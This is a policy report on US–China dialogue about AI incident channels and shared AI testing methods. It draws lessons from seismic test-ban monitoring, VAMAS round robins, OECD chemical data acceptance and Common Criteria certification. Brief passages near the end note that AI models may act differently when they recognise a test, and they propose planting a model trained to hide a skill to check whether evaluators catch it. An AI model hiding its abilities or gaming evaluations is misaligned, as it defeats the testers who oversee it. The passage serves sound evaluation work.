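Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the discussions that week as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The United States proposed that each government notify the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) discusses this idea and the mistrust that could defeat it. The United States had also suggested asking American and Chinese companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

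Xi's state visit to Washington then produced the main agreement of the year. In the AI passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments commit to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two commitments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

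The American and Chinese statements differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement still used the term AI.

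Neither this agreement nor any other that the two governments published in 2026 covered testing standards. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese social media account linked to state television, listed three subjects the two sides might discuss in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify AI risks and grade their severity, how to settle the rules for reporting incidents, and how to give other countries more of a voice. The first is the closest to testing standards, since common severity grades would be a useful foundation for common tests, but nobody has announced any such grades.

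It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 11 November Bessent said the United States had begun work on a new round of talks and the two countries were building direct channels for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

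On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month. Apparently, neither government had announced a session or published a result by early December. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent had expected the talks, or the meeting may have been postponed. The leaders' next chance to discuss the dialogue is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

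The incident channel may create some demand for shared definitions. For example, a Chinese company's AI agent might get into an American hospital's computers, read some files and stop. If China reserved the channel for incidents that cause physical damage, while the United States expected a call about any unauthorised access, the Americans would conclude that China had hidden the incident. The two sides would have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what information to give. A technical group could draft those rules more easily than a summit.

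Agreeing on rules would not guarantee that one country answers when another calls. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had flown across the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call the Chinese military on a crisis line, but Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### How ambitious should a US–China group be?

Several American organisations have suggested ways to include testing in the talks. The earliest suggestion came in *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed regular meetings on a few practical subjects, in which both sides would get through their complaints quickly and move on. It argued that sharing standards and procedures for testing AI would be good for safety and trust, and would be politically achievable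 because most AI systems are civilian.

That last argument has weakened since 2024. American security agencies now lead the testing of cyber abilities and keep the benchmark secret, and Bessent talks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. The blueprint still makes sense for subjects such as fraud, data leaks and errors in different languages, where neither government has much to hide.

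The Center for American Progress was more ambitious. It wanted the September talks to deal with loss of control and with ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and it proposed five results:

- an emergency channel for urgent AI safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on how each country uses testing and restrictions to moderate the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting
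- a declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

Officials, scientists, companies and non-profits from both countries would join the working group. They would also explore a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" for AI abilities that could cause serious harm, though the United States would consult its allies before seriously considering a joint arrangement. By the end of September, the governments had agreed on the channel and set a month for more talks. They had not announced a working group on testing or any of the other results.

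In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) describes a more limited form of cooperation called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, without binding promises to the other. They would meet to share what they had learned, including how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Without such contact, each government will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety, which gives it a reason to rush its own AI development.

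Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. An official who says China tests for a risk may be lying, but a long technical conversation makes it fairly obvious whether anyone has thought about the problem. Sheehan would also end the talks if China offered safety measures only in exchange for American chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession is unlikely to carry out the measures well.

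This approach fits the events of 2026 better than the more ambitious plan, but it would not give the two countries comparable results, because their laboratories could both improve their tests and still measure the same danger in different ways. To compare results, they would need to agree on at least some common tasks, settings and reporting rules.

The Asia Society sees a more practical difficulty, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test models have little power, and those in charge lack that knowledge. In the United States, CAISI has the testers, while the Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little background in AI. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the technical capacity to assess a model and cannot give orders to the security and industry ministries.

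China doesn't have a direct counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is a network that doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

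The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to develop over at least one or two years, in which technical bodies discuss evaluation and political and security officials supervise them. The first joint measures would deal with risks both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. A working group could adopt this structure immediately by asking each country to send two delegates, one who runs tests and one who can commit the government. Otherwise the testers might spend a year on a method that no ministry had promised to use.

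Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for dialogue between the two countries. The former officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics also included weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and risks from non-state actors. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they have negotiated with China.

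### What experts agreed about testing military AI

In unofficial talks, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have already agreed on how to test weapons and other military systems that rely on AI, a more sensitive subject than chatbots. They completed their paper in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion and revision, and CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises it. Earlier meetings had included academics and former officials, and some participants came from Russia.

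The experts agreed on 22 practices. Developers should plan for testing from the start of a design and keep testing throughout a system's life. Test conditions should match real use as closely as possible, and testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts. Before a military moves a system into a new setting, it should check again for hazards. An AI that identifies vehicles well in a desert may confuse them in snow. Test plans should also identify catastrophic errors in advance, particularly in strategic command systems, and explain how to prevent, detect and correct them.

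Some of the practices concern relations between states. Governments should exchange lessons from testing, publish parts of their methods and consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. They should also consider the UN's role and whether some of the practices could become binding. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle, which means pausing for review when a new system's effects are unknown or disputed.

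This is good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on how to organise a test. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the participants spoke only for themselves and did not have to reveal how any army tests its weapons. The practices are also general, with no pass mark, number of trials or set of test scenarios, so two armies could follow all 22 and reach opposite verdicts on the same drone. The Network's eight principles have the same limitation even though its members are mostly allies, so political rivalry is only part of the reason international agreements on testing stay vague.

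A civilian group that included the United States and China could probably write a similar list fairly quickly, since much of the military list would apply to a bank's AI agent with few changes. Setting numbers would take longer, because someone would have to run trials and show the others the results.

### What governments would keep secret

| A government may withhold | Reason | What it could share instead |
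|---|---|---|
| The score at which a model counts as dangerous | It could reveal what the country's own hackers can do, or where its defences are weak | A description of each danger level in words |
| Test questions about weapons | Good answers could help someone build one | The study design and harmless substitute tasks |
| Access to unreleased models | A rival could copy abilities or look for ways around safeguards | Results in a common format |
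| Techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities | They may also help developers build those abilities | The general approach and its known weaknesses |
| Full records of an incident | They could show attackers which systems are vulnerable | The time, type and severity, and whether the danger is over |

Access to models is probably the hardest issue. The Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, while people in Washington may see this as a demand for sensitive technology. The American suspicion has a technical basis, because a laboratory that sends a model 10,000 difficult prompts can use the answers to train its own model. This is called distillation, and the United States accuses Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. Meanwhile, China sees close cooperation between American companies and security agencies as a sign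 that the companies are becoming part of the national security state.

The talks can reveal more than a government intends. Chow quotes former American officials who favour them partly because they offer insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably see this risk and may answer technical questions cautiously.

Some testing techniques are riskier to share than others. A method for finding out whether a model can design a pathogen may contain hints for training it to do so, but a rule for calculating error bars does not. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. Nobody can measure these percentages precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement in difficult cases.

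The American nuclear laboratories offer one precedent for partial sharing. Since April 2024, they and the agency that oversees them have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under top-secret conditions. They also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests. The tests remain secret, but other developers are receiving the method behind the software through the Frontier Model Forum. The United States and China could similarly share rules for containing AI agents, since such rules protect third parties and reveal little about what a model can do.

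Rival laboratories could also check a test method without exchanging secrets. For example, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download the same open-weight model, ask it the same 500 harmless questions under the same written instructions, and publish their scores and settings. If the scores were ten points apart, the two institutions could compare settings to look for the cause, as the British, American and Singaporean institutes did in the Network's pilot.

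The main obstacle would be political. The Asia Society finds that American officials, including those from the testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. The exercise would also provide no evidence about closed models or classified tests. But it could start with two teams and a public model, and it would give SC 42 some evidence about whether American and Chinese laboratories can follow the same instructions and get the same result.

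## What happened when other fields tried out test methods together first?

Laboratories in competing countries have tried out test methods together, and two of these projects are well documented. The Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, worked from 1976 to 1996 on how to detect underground nuclear explosions. VAMAS, a materials-testing project that grew out of a G7 summit in 1982, still compares laboratories' results and passes what it learns to standards organisations.

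### Seismologists with a narrow task

Scientists from East and West first met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that explosions in the air or the ocean were easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder because they can look like earthquakes. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which would correctly identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet Union expected to number about 20 a year and the United States about 100. Nobody built the posts, and the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions.

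After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a continuing group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set one up. The group was to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres that would use the data to detect, locate and identify seismic events. The conference did not ask it to negotiate a ban or decide whether a country had broken one.

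Any member of the conference could send experts, and other countries could join by invitation. Experts from 27 countries came to at least one of the first four sessions. The United States and West Germany took part from the first session, and the Soviet Union and East Germany soon joined. China was taking part by 1986. The group had two chairs in 20 years, both Swedish, and one scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of Norway.

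Five study groups, each led by two experts, did much of the detailed work. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), three of these pairs had one expert from a NATO country and one from a Warsaw Pact country. For example, a West German and a Czechoslovak led the work on which data to exchange. The full group adopted its reports by consensus but put national findings in appendices that did not need everyone's agreement, so a country could record an awkward result without holding up the report.

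Politics still entered the group's discussions at times. In March 1986, some delegations insisted that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought such questions were outside its responsibilities. The group recorded both views and planned its next session.

### Three lists of the same earthquakes

The group tested sending data on a small scale in 1980 and 1981. Its first full test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, with 75 stations in 37 countries. Analysts read the arrival time and strength of each signal from the recordings and sent these figures over the network that weather services use. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington then worked out where and when each earthquake or explosion had happened.

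Many of the problems were mundane. About a quarter of the data never reached any centre, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). On average, 89% of the data from northern-hemisphere stations arrived, but only 44% from the southern hemisphere, where each station mattered more because there were so few. The group had planned a fourth centre in Lima, but Peru's lines could not carry the traffic. Nearly half the messages contained some irregularity, which took staff hours to correct by hand, and one message arrived 24 times.

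The three centres also produced different lists of events. In the 49 days of the main phase, Moscow listed 415 events, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. Stockholm and Washington each confirmed 87% of Moscow's events, but Moscow's list included fewer than half of theirs.

One reason was that the centres had received different data, and another was that they used different rules. Stockholm and Washington ran a program that the group had distributed in advance, and set it to find as many events as possible. Moscow used its own program, which needed reports from more stations to give a stable answer. Events based on five stations or fewer made up about 40% of the Stockholm and Washington lists over the whole test, but only 24% of Moscow's. It was unclear whether the longer lists were better, because some of the events based on few stations might not have been real.

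For the last two weeks, the centres exchanged draft lists and discussed the differences before publishing final ones. Moscow then listed 69% of Stockholm's events, up from about 39% in the previous five weeks. The improvement came mainly from Moscow, whose list grew from about 7 events a day to 11, while Stockholm's hardly changed in length. The discussions may not account for all of the improvement, since the stations and centres had also had more practice by then. Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence than independent agreement, because one centre can persuade another to accept its mistakes. AI laboratories that compare results should therefore record their own scores before discussing them, and publish both the original and the revised scores.

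After the test, the group wanted digital recording at every station, clearer definitions and at least six weeks of preparation instead of two. It also made weekly reports to the test's coordinator a rule. Participants had improvised these reports during the test, and with them the coordinator, Peter McGregor of Australia, could find faults while there was still time to fix them.

### From four data centres to one

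The second test, in 1991, ran for 42 days and involved 34 countries and 60 stations. Stations now sent waveforms, which are recordings of the ground's movement, as well as the figures analysts had read from them. Canberra became the fourth data centre, and fast links connected all four. Fewer than 2% of the messages had format errors.

The centres still disagreed, despite better equipment and fuller data. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that only about 40% of the events in the centres' final lists appeared in all four lists, and 60% in at least three. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 1984, because there were more centres and the stations reported more small local tremors. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts.

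A later progress report to the Conference on Disarmament describes how the group then reconsidered the design of the whole system. For its third test, it replaced the four centres with one in Arlington, Virginia. This avoided conflicting results between centres, but any mistake the single centre made would go into everybody's list. Participating countries could still get the data and check the results, and the group recommended regular reviews by independent outside experts.

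The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, and by August 1996, 60 countries had contributed to it. The main problems were that the network detected events much better in some regions than in others, and that its communications needed to be cheaper and more secure. Estimates of an event's depth and magnitude also needed work. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) adds that some stations made important contributions without meeting the group's strict technical specifications. Admitting only fully compliant stations would have made the network worse.

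| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Duration | Two months | 42 days | Five years |
| Main problem | A quarter of the data never arrived | Fewer than half the events appeared in all four lists | Uneven coverage and weak security |
| What the group changed or recommended | Digital stations, clearer instructions and longer preparation | A single data centre | More even coverage, better security and outside reviews |

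### Why a working method did not bring a treaty

Formal negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators were to take the group's work into account. The treaty's monitoring system was to have 337 facilities, including 170 seismic stations, according to FAS, an American science-policy organisation. In August 1996, before the treaty opened for signature, 70 of these seismic stations were already taking part in the group's third test. The centre in Virginia ran until February 2000, and its software moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna in stages, the last in early 2002. Many of the experts later worked for the organisation or represented their countries there.

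Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies and credited this largely to the group. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and so hardly neutral, but the number of stations already running supports this view.

However, the group had agreed on the outline of a system in March 1978, almost 16 years before the negotiations began. Even earlier, by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor explosions about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the partial ban. Countries had lacked what Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, call a "window of political opportunity", which opened after the Cold War.

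Even then, the talks at the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus, ended in August 1996 without agreement, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, describes how supporters bypassed India and took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

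The treaty still isn't in force. According to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), it takes effect 180 days after all 44 countries on a fixed list have ratified it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, while the United States was still hosting the experimental data centre. American scientists had helped to show that monitoring worked, but this did not persuade enough senators.

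The monitoring system works anyway, and it detected the Indian and Pakistani explosions of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Under the treaty, governments rather than the organisation's staff judge whether a suspicious event was a violation. When the political opportunity came, negotiators needed less than three years to agree on the treaty, and the group's work probably saved them a good deal of time. An AI testing group could similarly hope to have its methods in regular use before governments agree to be bound by the results.

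### VAMAS: trying the method before writing the standard

The Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS) deals with the problem of buyers and sellers not trusting the same test methods. A German company might say its new ceramic can withstand a certain load, and a Japanese customer might measure 20% less. Unless both trust the test method, they cannot tell whether the ceramic is worse than promised or one of them measured it badly. NIST's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards* traces the project to the 1982 G7 summit and says its purpose is to promote trade in products that depend on advanced materials.

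Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Communities founded the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS). Its members now come from 16 economies, including Australia, according to *Underpinning standards development for advanced materials*. It works through technical working areas, each devoted to a type of material or measurement. A steering committee approves new areas and projects and appoints the chairs, while project leaders manage the research (BMTA, *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS)*, 2019). The American and British national measurement laboratories, NIST and NPL, run the secretariat in alternating three-year terms.

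NIMS's *Research Activities* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers from several countries first agree on the technical basis for a test method. They then hold a round robin, where each laboratory measures the same material by the same written method. The results show how repeatable and reproducible the method is, and the researchers can revise unclear instructions before the method becomes a standard.

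The organisers also have rules for the comparison itself. VAMAS (2017) combined existing ISO guidance on checking a test method, checking a laboratory's competence, and producing reference materials, which are samples with well-established properties. The distinctions matter when results differ. If one laboratory out of ten is far from the others, it probably made a mistake, but if all ten are scattered, the instructions are more likely to be at fault. An AI group could borrow much of this guidance.

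NPL led laboratories from around the world in the first international comparison of measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Manufacturers often check graphene's quality by Raman spectroscopy, in which they shine a laser on the sample and analyse the light that scatters back. *Improving the accuracy of international standards for graphene* (West, 2022) reports that the comparison identified improvements that reduced measurement uncertainty, in some cases by a factor of 15.

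If a measurement has an uncertainty of 15%, a buyer cannot reliably detect a 5% difference between two suppliers, but with an uncertainty of 1% the difference is obvious. If the original uncertainty had been purely random, the laboratories would have needed 225 times as many measurements to achieve the same reduction, from 15% to 1%, by averaging.

The results were to form the basis of an ISO/IEC standard on Raman spectroscopy, which was still in development in June 2022. NPL's *Standardisation traceability* also describes a vocabulary for graphene and similar materials that ISO published in 2024. The vocabulary defines terms such as "few-layer graphene" and names the main measurement techniques, but a vocabulary does not include instructions for carrying out a measurement.

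The VAMAS working area on ceramics has been active since 1987 and, according to Quinn's *VARMAS After Twelve*, has contributed to many national and international standard test methods. In surface analysis, which examines the outermost layers of a material, VAMAS and ISO divided the work. Powell and Shimizu's *Importance of VAMAS and ISO in Developing Reference Standards and Documentary Standards* describes how a VAMAS group developed reference standards and an ISO committee wrote the documents.

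According to iTeh's *VAMAS*, an agreement between VAMAS and ISO allows ISO to publish VAMAS results as a Technology Trends Assessment when a subject is not ready for a full standard. This type of document is meant for the early stages of a technology.

VAMAS has set up 45 working areas and, with over 500 participants, completed or begun more than 80 projects, only about two a year. The number of projects may understate VAMAS's influence, because one comparison can support several standards. But these figures do not show how many standards resulted or whether companies use them.

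### What the two projects had in common

Both projects had a limited technical task and someone else to take over afterwards. The seismologists left the treaty to diplomats, and VAMAS leaves formal standards to ISO and similar bodies. The Network of AI institutes has a similarly limited task, but it has no comparable arrangement with SC 42.

They also expected their first attempts to go wrong. The seismologists' three tests each used a different system, and the biggest change, from four data centres to one, came after a test that had gone fairly well technically. The Network also learned from each of its three exercises, but the last known one was in July 2025. To follow the seismologists' example, it should now have outside laboratories try out its written guidance.

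Openness made it easier to find mistakes. During the 1984 test, messages went to all participating countries, although some had lines too slow to receive everything. IRIS, a seismological data archive, still holds data on 3,000 events from the 1991 test, so an outside researcher who doubts one of the lists can check the recordings.

These similarities do not prove that the groups succeeded because of a limited mandate, repeated trials and open data. Other groups may have had all three and achieved little. The experts' home institutions also paid for stations, computers and staff over many years, which may have mattered just as much.

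### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Earthquakes and metals hardly change between tests. The seismologists could take seven years to prepare their second test because the earthquakes of 1991 produced the same kinds of waves as those of 1984. But an AI developer may replace or withdraw a model within months, so a group that worked at the seismologists' pace would often finish its method after the models it had studied were gone.

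Open-weight models offer a partial solution. A laboratory can keep a copy of the model's parameters and run it with the same software years later. In one respect this is better than a metal sample, because laboratories can copy a model easily and exactly, whereas strength tests often destroy the sample. A working group could keep a few such models as reference materials and ask every new laboratory to test them. This would show whether a laboratory follows the method correctly, but not whether the method still suits the newest models, a problem the Network found with limits on how much text an agent may process.

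AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which a piece of metal or an earthquake cannot do. A government, however, can try to muffle a nuclear explosion to hide it. The seismologists' large tests dealt mainly with natural earthquakes, so they showed that the network could locate ordinary events, but not that it could detect an explosion someone was trying to hide. By the end of the 1991 test, the group had not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which governments would need to know to enforce a ban.

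AI laboratories could make the same omission if they compared results only on cooperative models. To avoid it, an organiser could train one copy of a model to hide a skill and send it to the laboratories with several normal copies, without telling them which was which. If most laboratories failed to find the altered copy, their agreement on the normal ones would give little assurance that their tests work.

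Secrecy is a harder problem for AI testing than it was for monitoring nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so the Soviet Union could not stop other countries from recording its tests. The United States paid for a large seismic station in Norway partly because the local geology was good for this. A company, however, can block outside testing of a closed AI model by refusing access.

Materials companies have secrets too, but a manufacturer can give a laboratory a ceramic bar without explaining how it was made. Similarly, an AI developer can let testers use a model over the internet without showing them its parameters. But the manufacturer cannot alter the bar once the laboratory has it, whereas the developer could see the test questions and change the model partway through the comparison. An agreement on AI testing would have to rule out both.

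The last difference is that AI laboratories have no independent check on whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. The seismologists planned to check the locations from their 1991 test against those of established earthquake agencies, and a ceramic breaks at some load whether or not anyone has agreed on a standard. Ten AI laboratories could follow the same instructions, report nearly the same score and still be wrong about the danger. An AI group would therefore need some studies of real use alongside its comparisons, even though such studies are slower and harder to repeat.

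## How have other fields got test results accepted across borders?

A government can insist on repeating a foreign test at home, even when laboratories in both countries get the same result. Chemicals, computer security and vehicles each have an international system for avoiding this. Participating countries have to accept each other's test data for chemicals, security certificates for computer products, and legal approvals for vehicles. Drug regulators, by contrast, share guidelines and a file format but make their own decisions.

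### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it has to show how the active ingredient affects people, animals and the environment. The tests cost about €21.5 million for each ingredient, and a government needs almost two person-years to review the results, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. If Japan required a slightly different fish test from Germany, the company might have to do both, killing more fish to get much the same information.

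The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, began working on chemical safety in 1971 with a few known dangers such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market every year, too many to deal with one at a time, so the members turned to common test methods. In 1981 the OECD's Council adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires each member to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD Test Guidelines and a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice.

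Each Test Guideline describes how to carry out one kind of test, such as a test for skin irritation. National coordinators appointed by their governments run the programme. After they accept a proposal, groups of experts from regulators, industry, universities and animal welfare organisations draft the method and comment on it. Several laboratories normally try the method on the same substances before the coordinators approve it and send it to the Council. A new guideline can take several years, and longer if nobody has tried the method in more than one laboratory when the work starts.

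The 1981 decision covers test data and leaves the conclusions to each government. If a Brazilian laboratory finds that a pesticide kills fish above a certain concentration, Canada has to accept the study, but it can still ban the pesticide while Brazil allows it away from rivers. This makes the system easier to join, because a government gives up the right to demand another fish test but can still decide how much harm to fish is acceptable.

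### Who checks the laboratories?

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) sets rules for how laboratories plan, carry out, record and archive a study. Staff have to write the plan before they start, keep the original measurements and note every departure from the plan, so an inspector can reconstruct years later what happened to each animal. A laboratory can follow these rules and still run a test that isn't worth doing, so the system also needs the Test Guidelines.

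Government inspectors check whether laboratories comply. A 1989 OECD act requires every member to have an inspection programme, and a country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask that laboratory's government about it.

Every ten years, a team of inspectors from other countries also visits each national inspection programme and writes a report, which all the members discuss. The OECD encourages companies to report any country that rejects a valid study, and gives them a password-protected website for describing differences in how countries apply GLP.

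Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system in stages. A country first takes part provisionally while it sets up its inspections, and the others must accept its data once it becomes a full participant. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants. The system's main weakness is probably that China, Russia and Indonesia are not among them, even though the OECD names all three among the countries whose growing industries are reducing its members' share of world production.

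Another limit is that agreeing on how to test chemicals does not ensure that they are tested. When the system began, tens of thousands of chemicals were already on the market. The members decided to start with those that at least one country made or imported at more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and their joint programme produced initial assessments of about 1,200 chemicals.

### How the OECD estimates the savings

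The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the organisation's whole chemical safety programme saves a net total of about €309.5 million a year (€317.9 million in savings minus €8.4 million in costs), up from €177 million in the OECD's 2010 report. Nearly all the savings come from companies not having to repeat tests.

Pesticides account for almost two-thirds of the savings. The OECD assumes that companies introduce 11 new ones a year and sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Without common methods, each region after the first would reject 35% of the existing data, and companies would have to repeat that share of the tests. In millions of euros, the yearly cost of testing would be

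11 × 21.5 × (1 + 2.5 × 0.35) ≈ 443.4.

With mutual acceptance, companies do each test once and pay €21.5 million per pesticide, or €236.5 million a year for 11 pesticides. This saves them €206.9 million a year, or almost €19 million per pesticide.

The 35% is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a survey that asked companies to imagine a world without the system, and nobody can check their answers. The OECD considers the figure conservative because countries would probably reject more of the data produced by a foreign method. The saving on pesticides would be €118 million if the true share were 20% and €296 million if it were 50%.

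The estimate includes the OECD's spending and the time and travel of national delegates, but apparently not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories, so it somewhat overstates the net saving. But the savings are 38 times the costs the OECD counted, so inspections would have to be very expensive to cancel them out. The OECD also estimates that the programme spares about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

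An AI working group could make a similar estimate by asking developers how often one government repeats another's tests. Repeats are probably rare today, because few governments require any tests. The chemical system saves so much money because many countries required the tests.

### Computer security: certificates that others accept

The Common Criteria are a standard and a method for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. ISO and IEC publish them as ISO/IEC 15408. The aim of the criteria, as quoted in a technical note published by Certinomis, is "comparability between the results of independent security evaluations".

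The standard catalogues two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements describe what a product should do, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords. Assurance requirements describe how thoroughly an evaluator has to check that it does. The manufacturer first lists the requirements its product is supposed to meet, either by writing its own list or by using a protection profile, a ready-made list for one type of product. A licensed laboratory then examines the product and its documents, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

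Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, show how thoroughly a product was checked. EAL1 involves basic tests of the product's functions. EAL4 adds a review of the design and some of the source code, and EAL7 requires a formal mathematical analysis of the design. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product, although people often assume it does. A firewall checked against very few security claims can get EAL4, and it may protect a company less well than one checked against many claims at EAL2.

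Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from May 2000, countries accept each other's certificates. It had 36 participants after Bangladesh and Cyprus joined in the summer of 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Both joined as "certificate consuming" participants, which accept certificates but do not issue recognised ones. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* lists Australia among the "certificate authorising" participants, which also issue certificates that the others must recognise. Before a new country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other participants observe its certification body during a real evaluation.

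Having two kinds of membership lets a country such as Cyprus buy tested products without paying for its own laboratories and certification body, but it has to trust other countries' work. This arrangement would suit AI testing because few countries can test a frontier model. However, the countries that only accept certificates may have little influence on the tests, much like Kenya in the Network's joint exercises.

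### Why recognition became narrower in 2014

At first, participants recognised certificates up to EAL4. A new version of the arrangement, ratified on 8 September 2014, lowered the general limit to EAL2. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from the German cybersecurity agency (not the British standards body with the same initials), lists what the participants still recognise:

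- certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, provided the evaluation follows the profile strictly
- other certificates, but only for checks up to EAL2 and for procedures to fix flaws after release
- certificates for the protection profiles themselves.

A manufacturer can get an EAL4 certificate, but other participants only have to recognise the part of the evaluation that EAL2 requires.

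The change followed a statement by a majority of the participants. According to *IEC 15408*, an encyclopaedia article on the standard, the statement also signalled a move away from assurance levels altogether. The majority wanted evaluations that gave comparable results at a reasonable cost. Higher levels leave more to the evaluator's judgement, so two laboratories reviewing the design of a network switch may look for different things and both truthfully report having reviewed it. A collaborative profile, which experts from several countries write for one type of product, can specify which tests both laboratories should run on a switch.

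The participants thus gave up some depth to make the results easier to compare. Several European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement, so a small group with similar laboratories can accept more from each other than a large one can. Expert communities update the profiles in public. One published proposed changes on the software platform GitHub and took comments until 8 December 2025.

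Manufacturers have long complained that evaluations are slow, expensive and too concerned with documents. It is hard to say how bad the problem is without comparable figures on cost and duration, but its causes are easy to see. An evaluator who has to confirm that a design description is complete will spend days reading a document that the manufacturer may have written only for the evaluation. The product also keeps changing, and if the manufacturer fixes a security hole a week after getting the certificate, careful customers have to choose between the certified version and the safer one.

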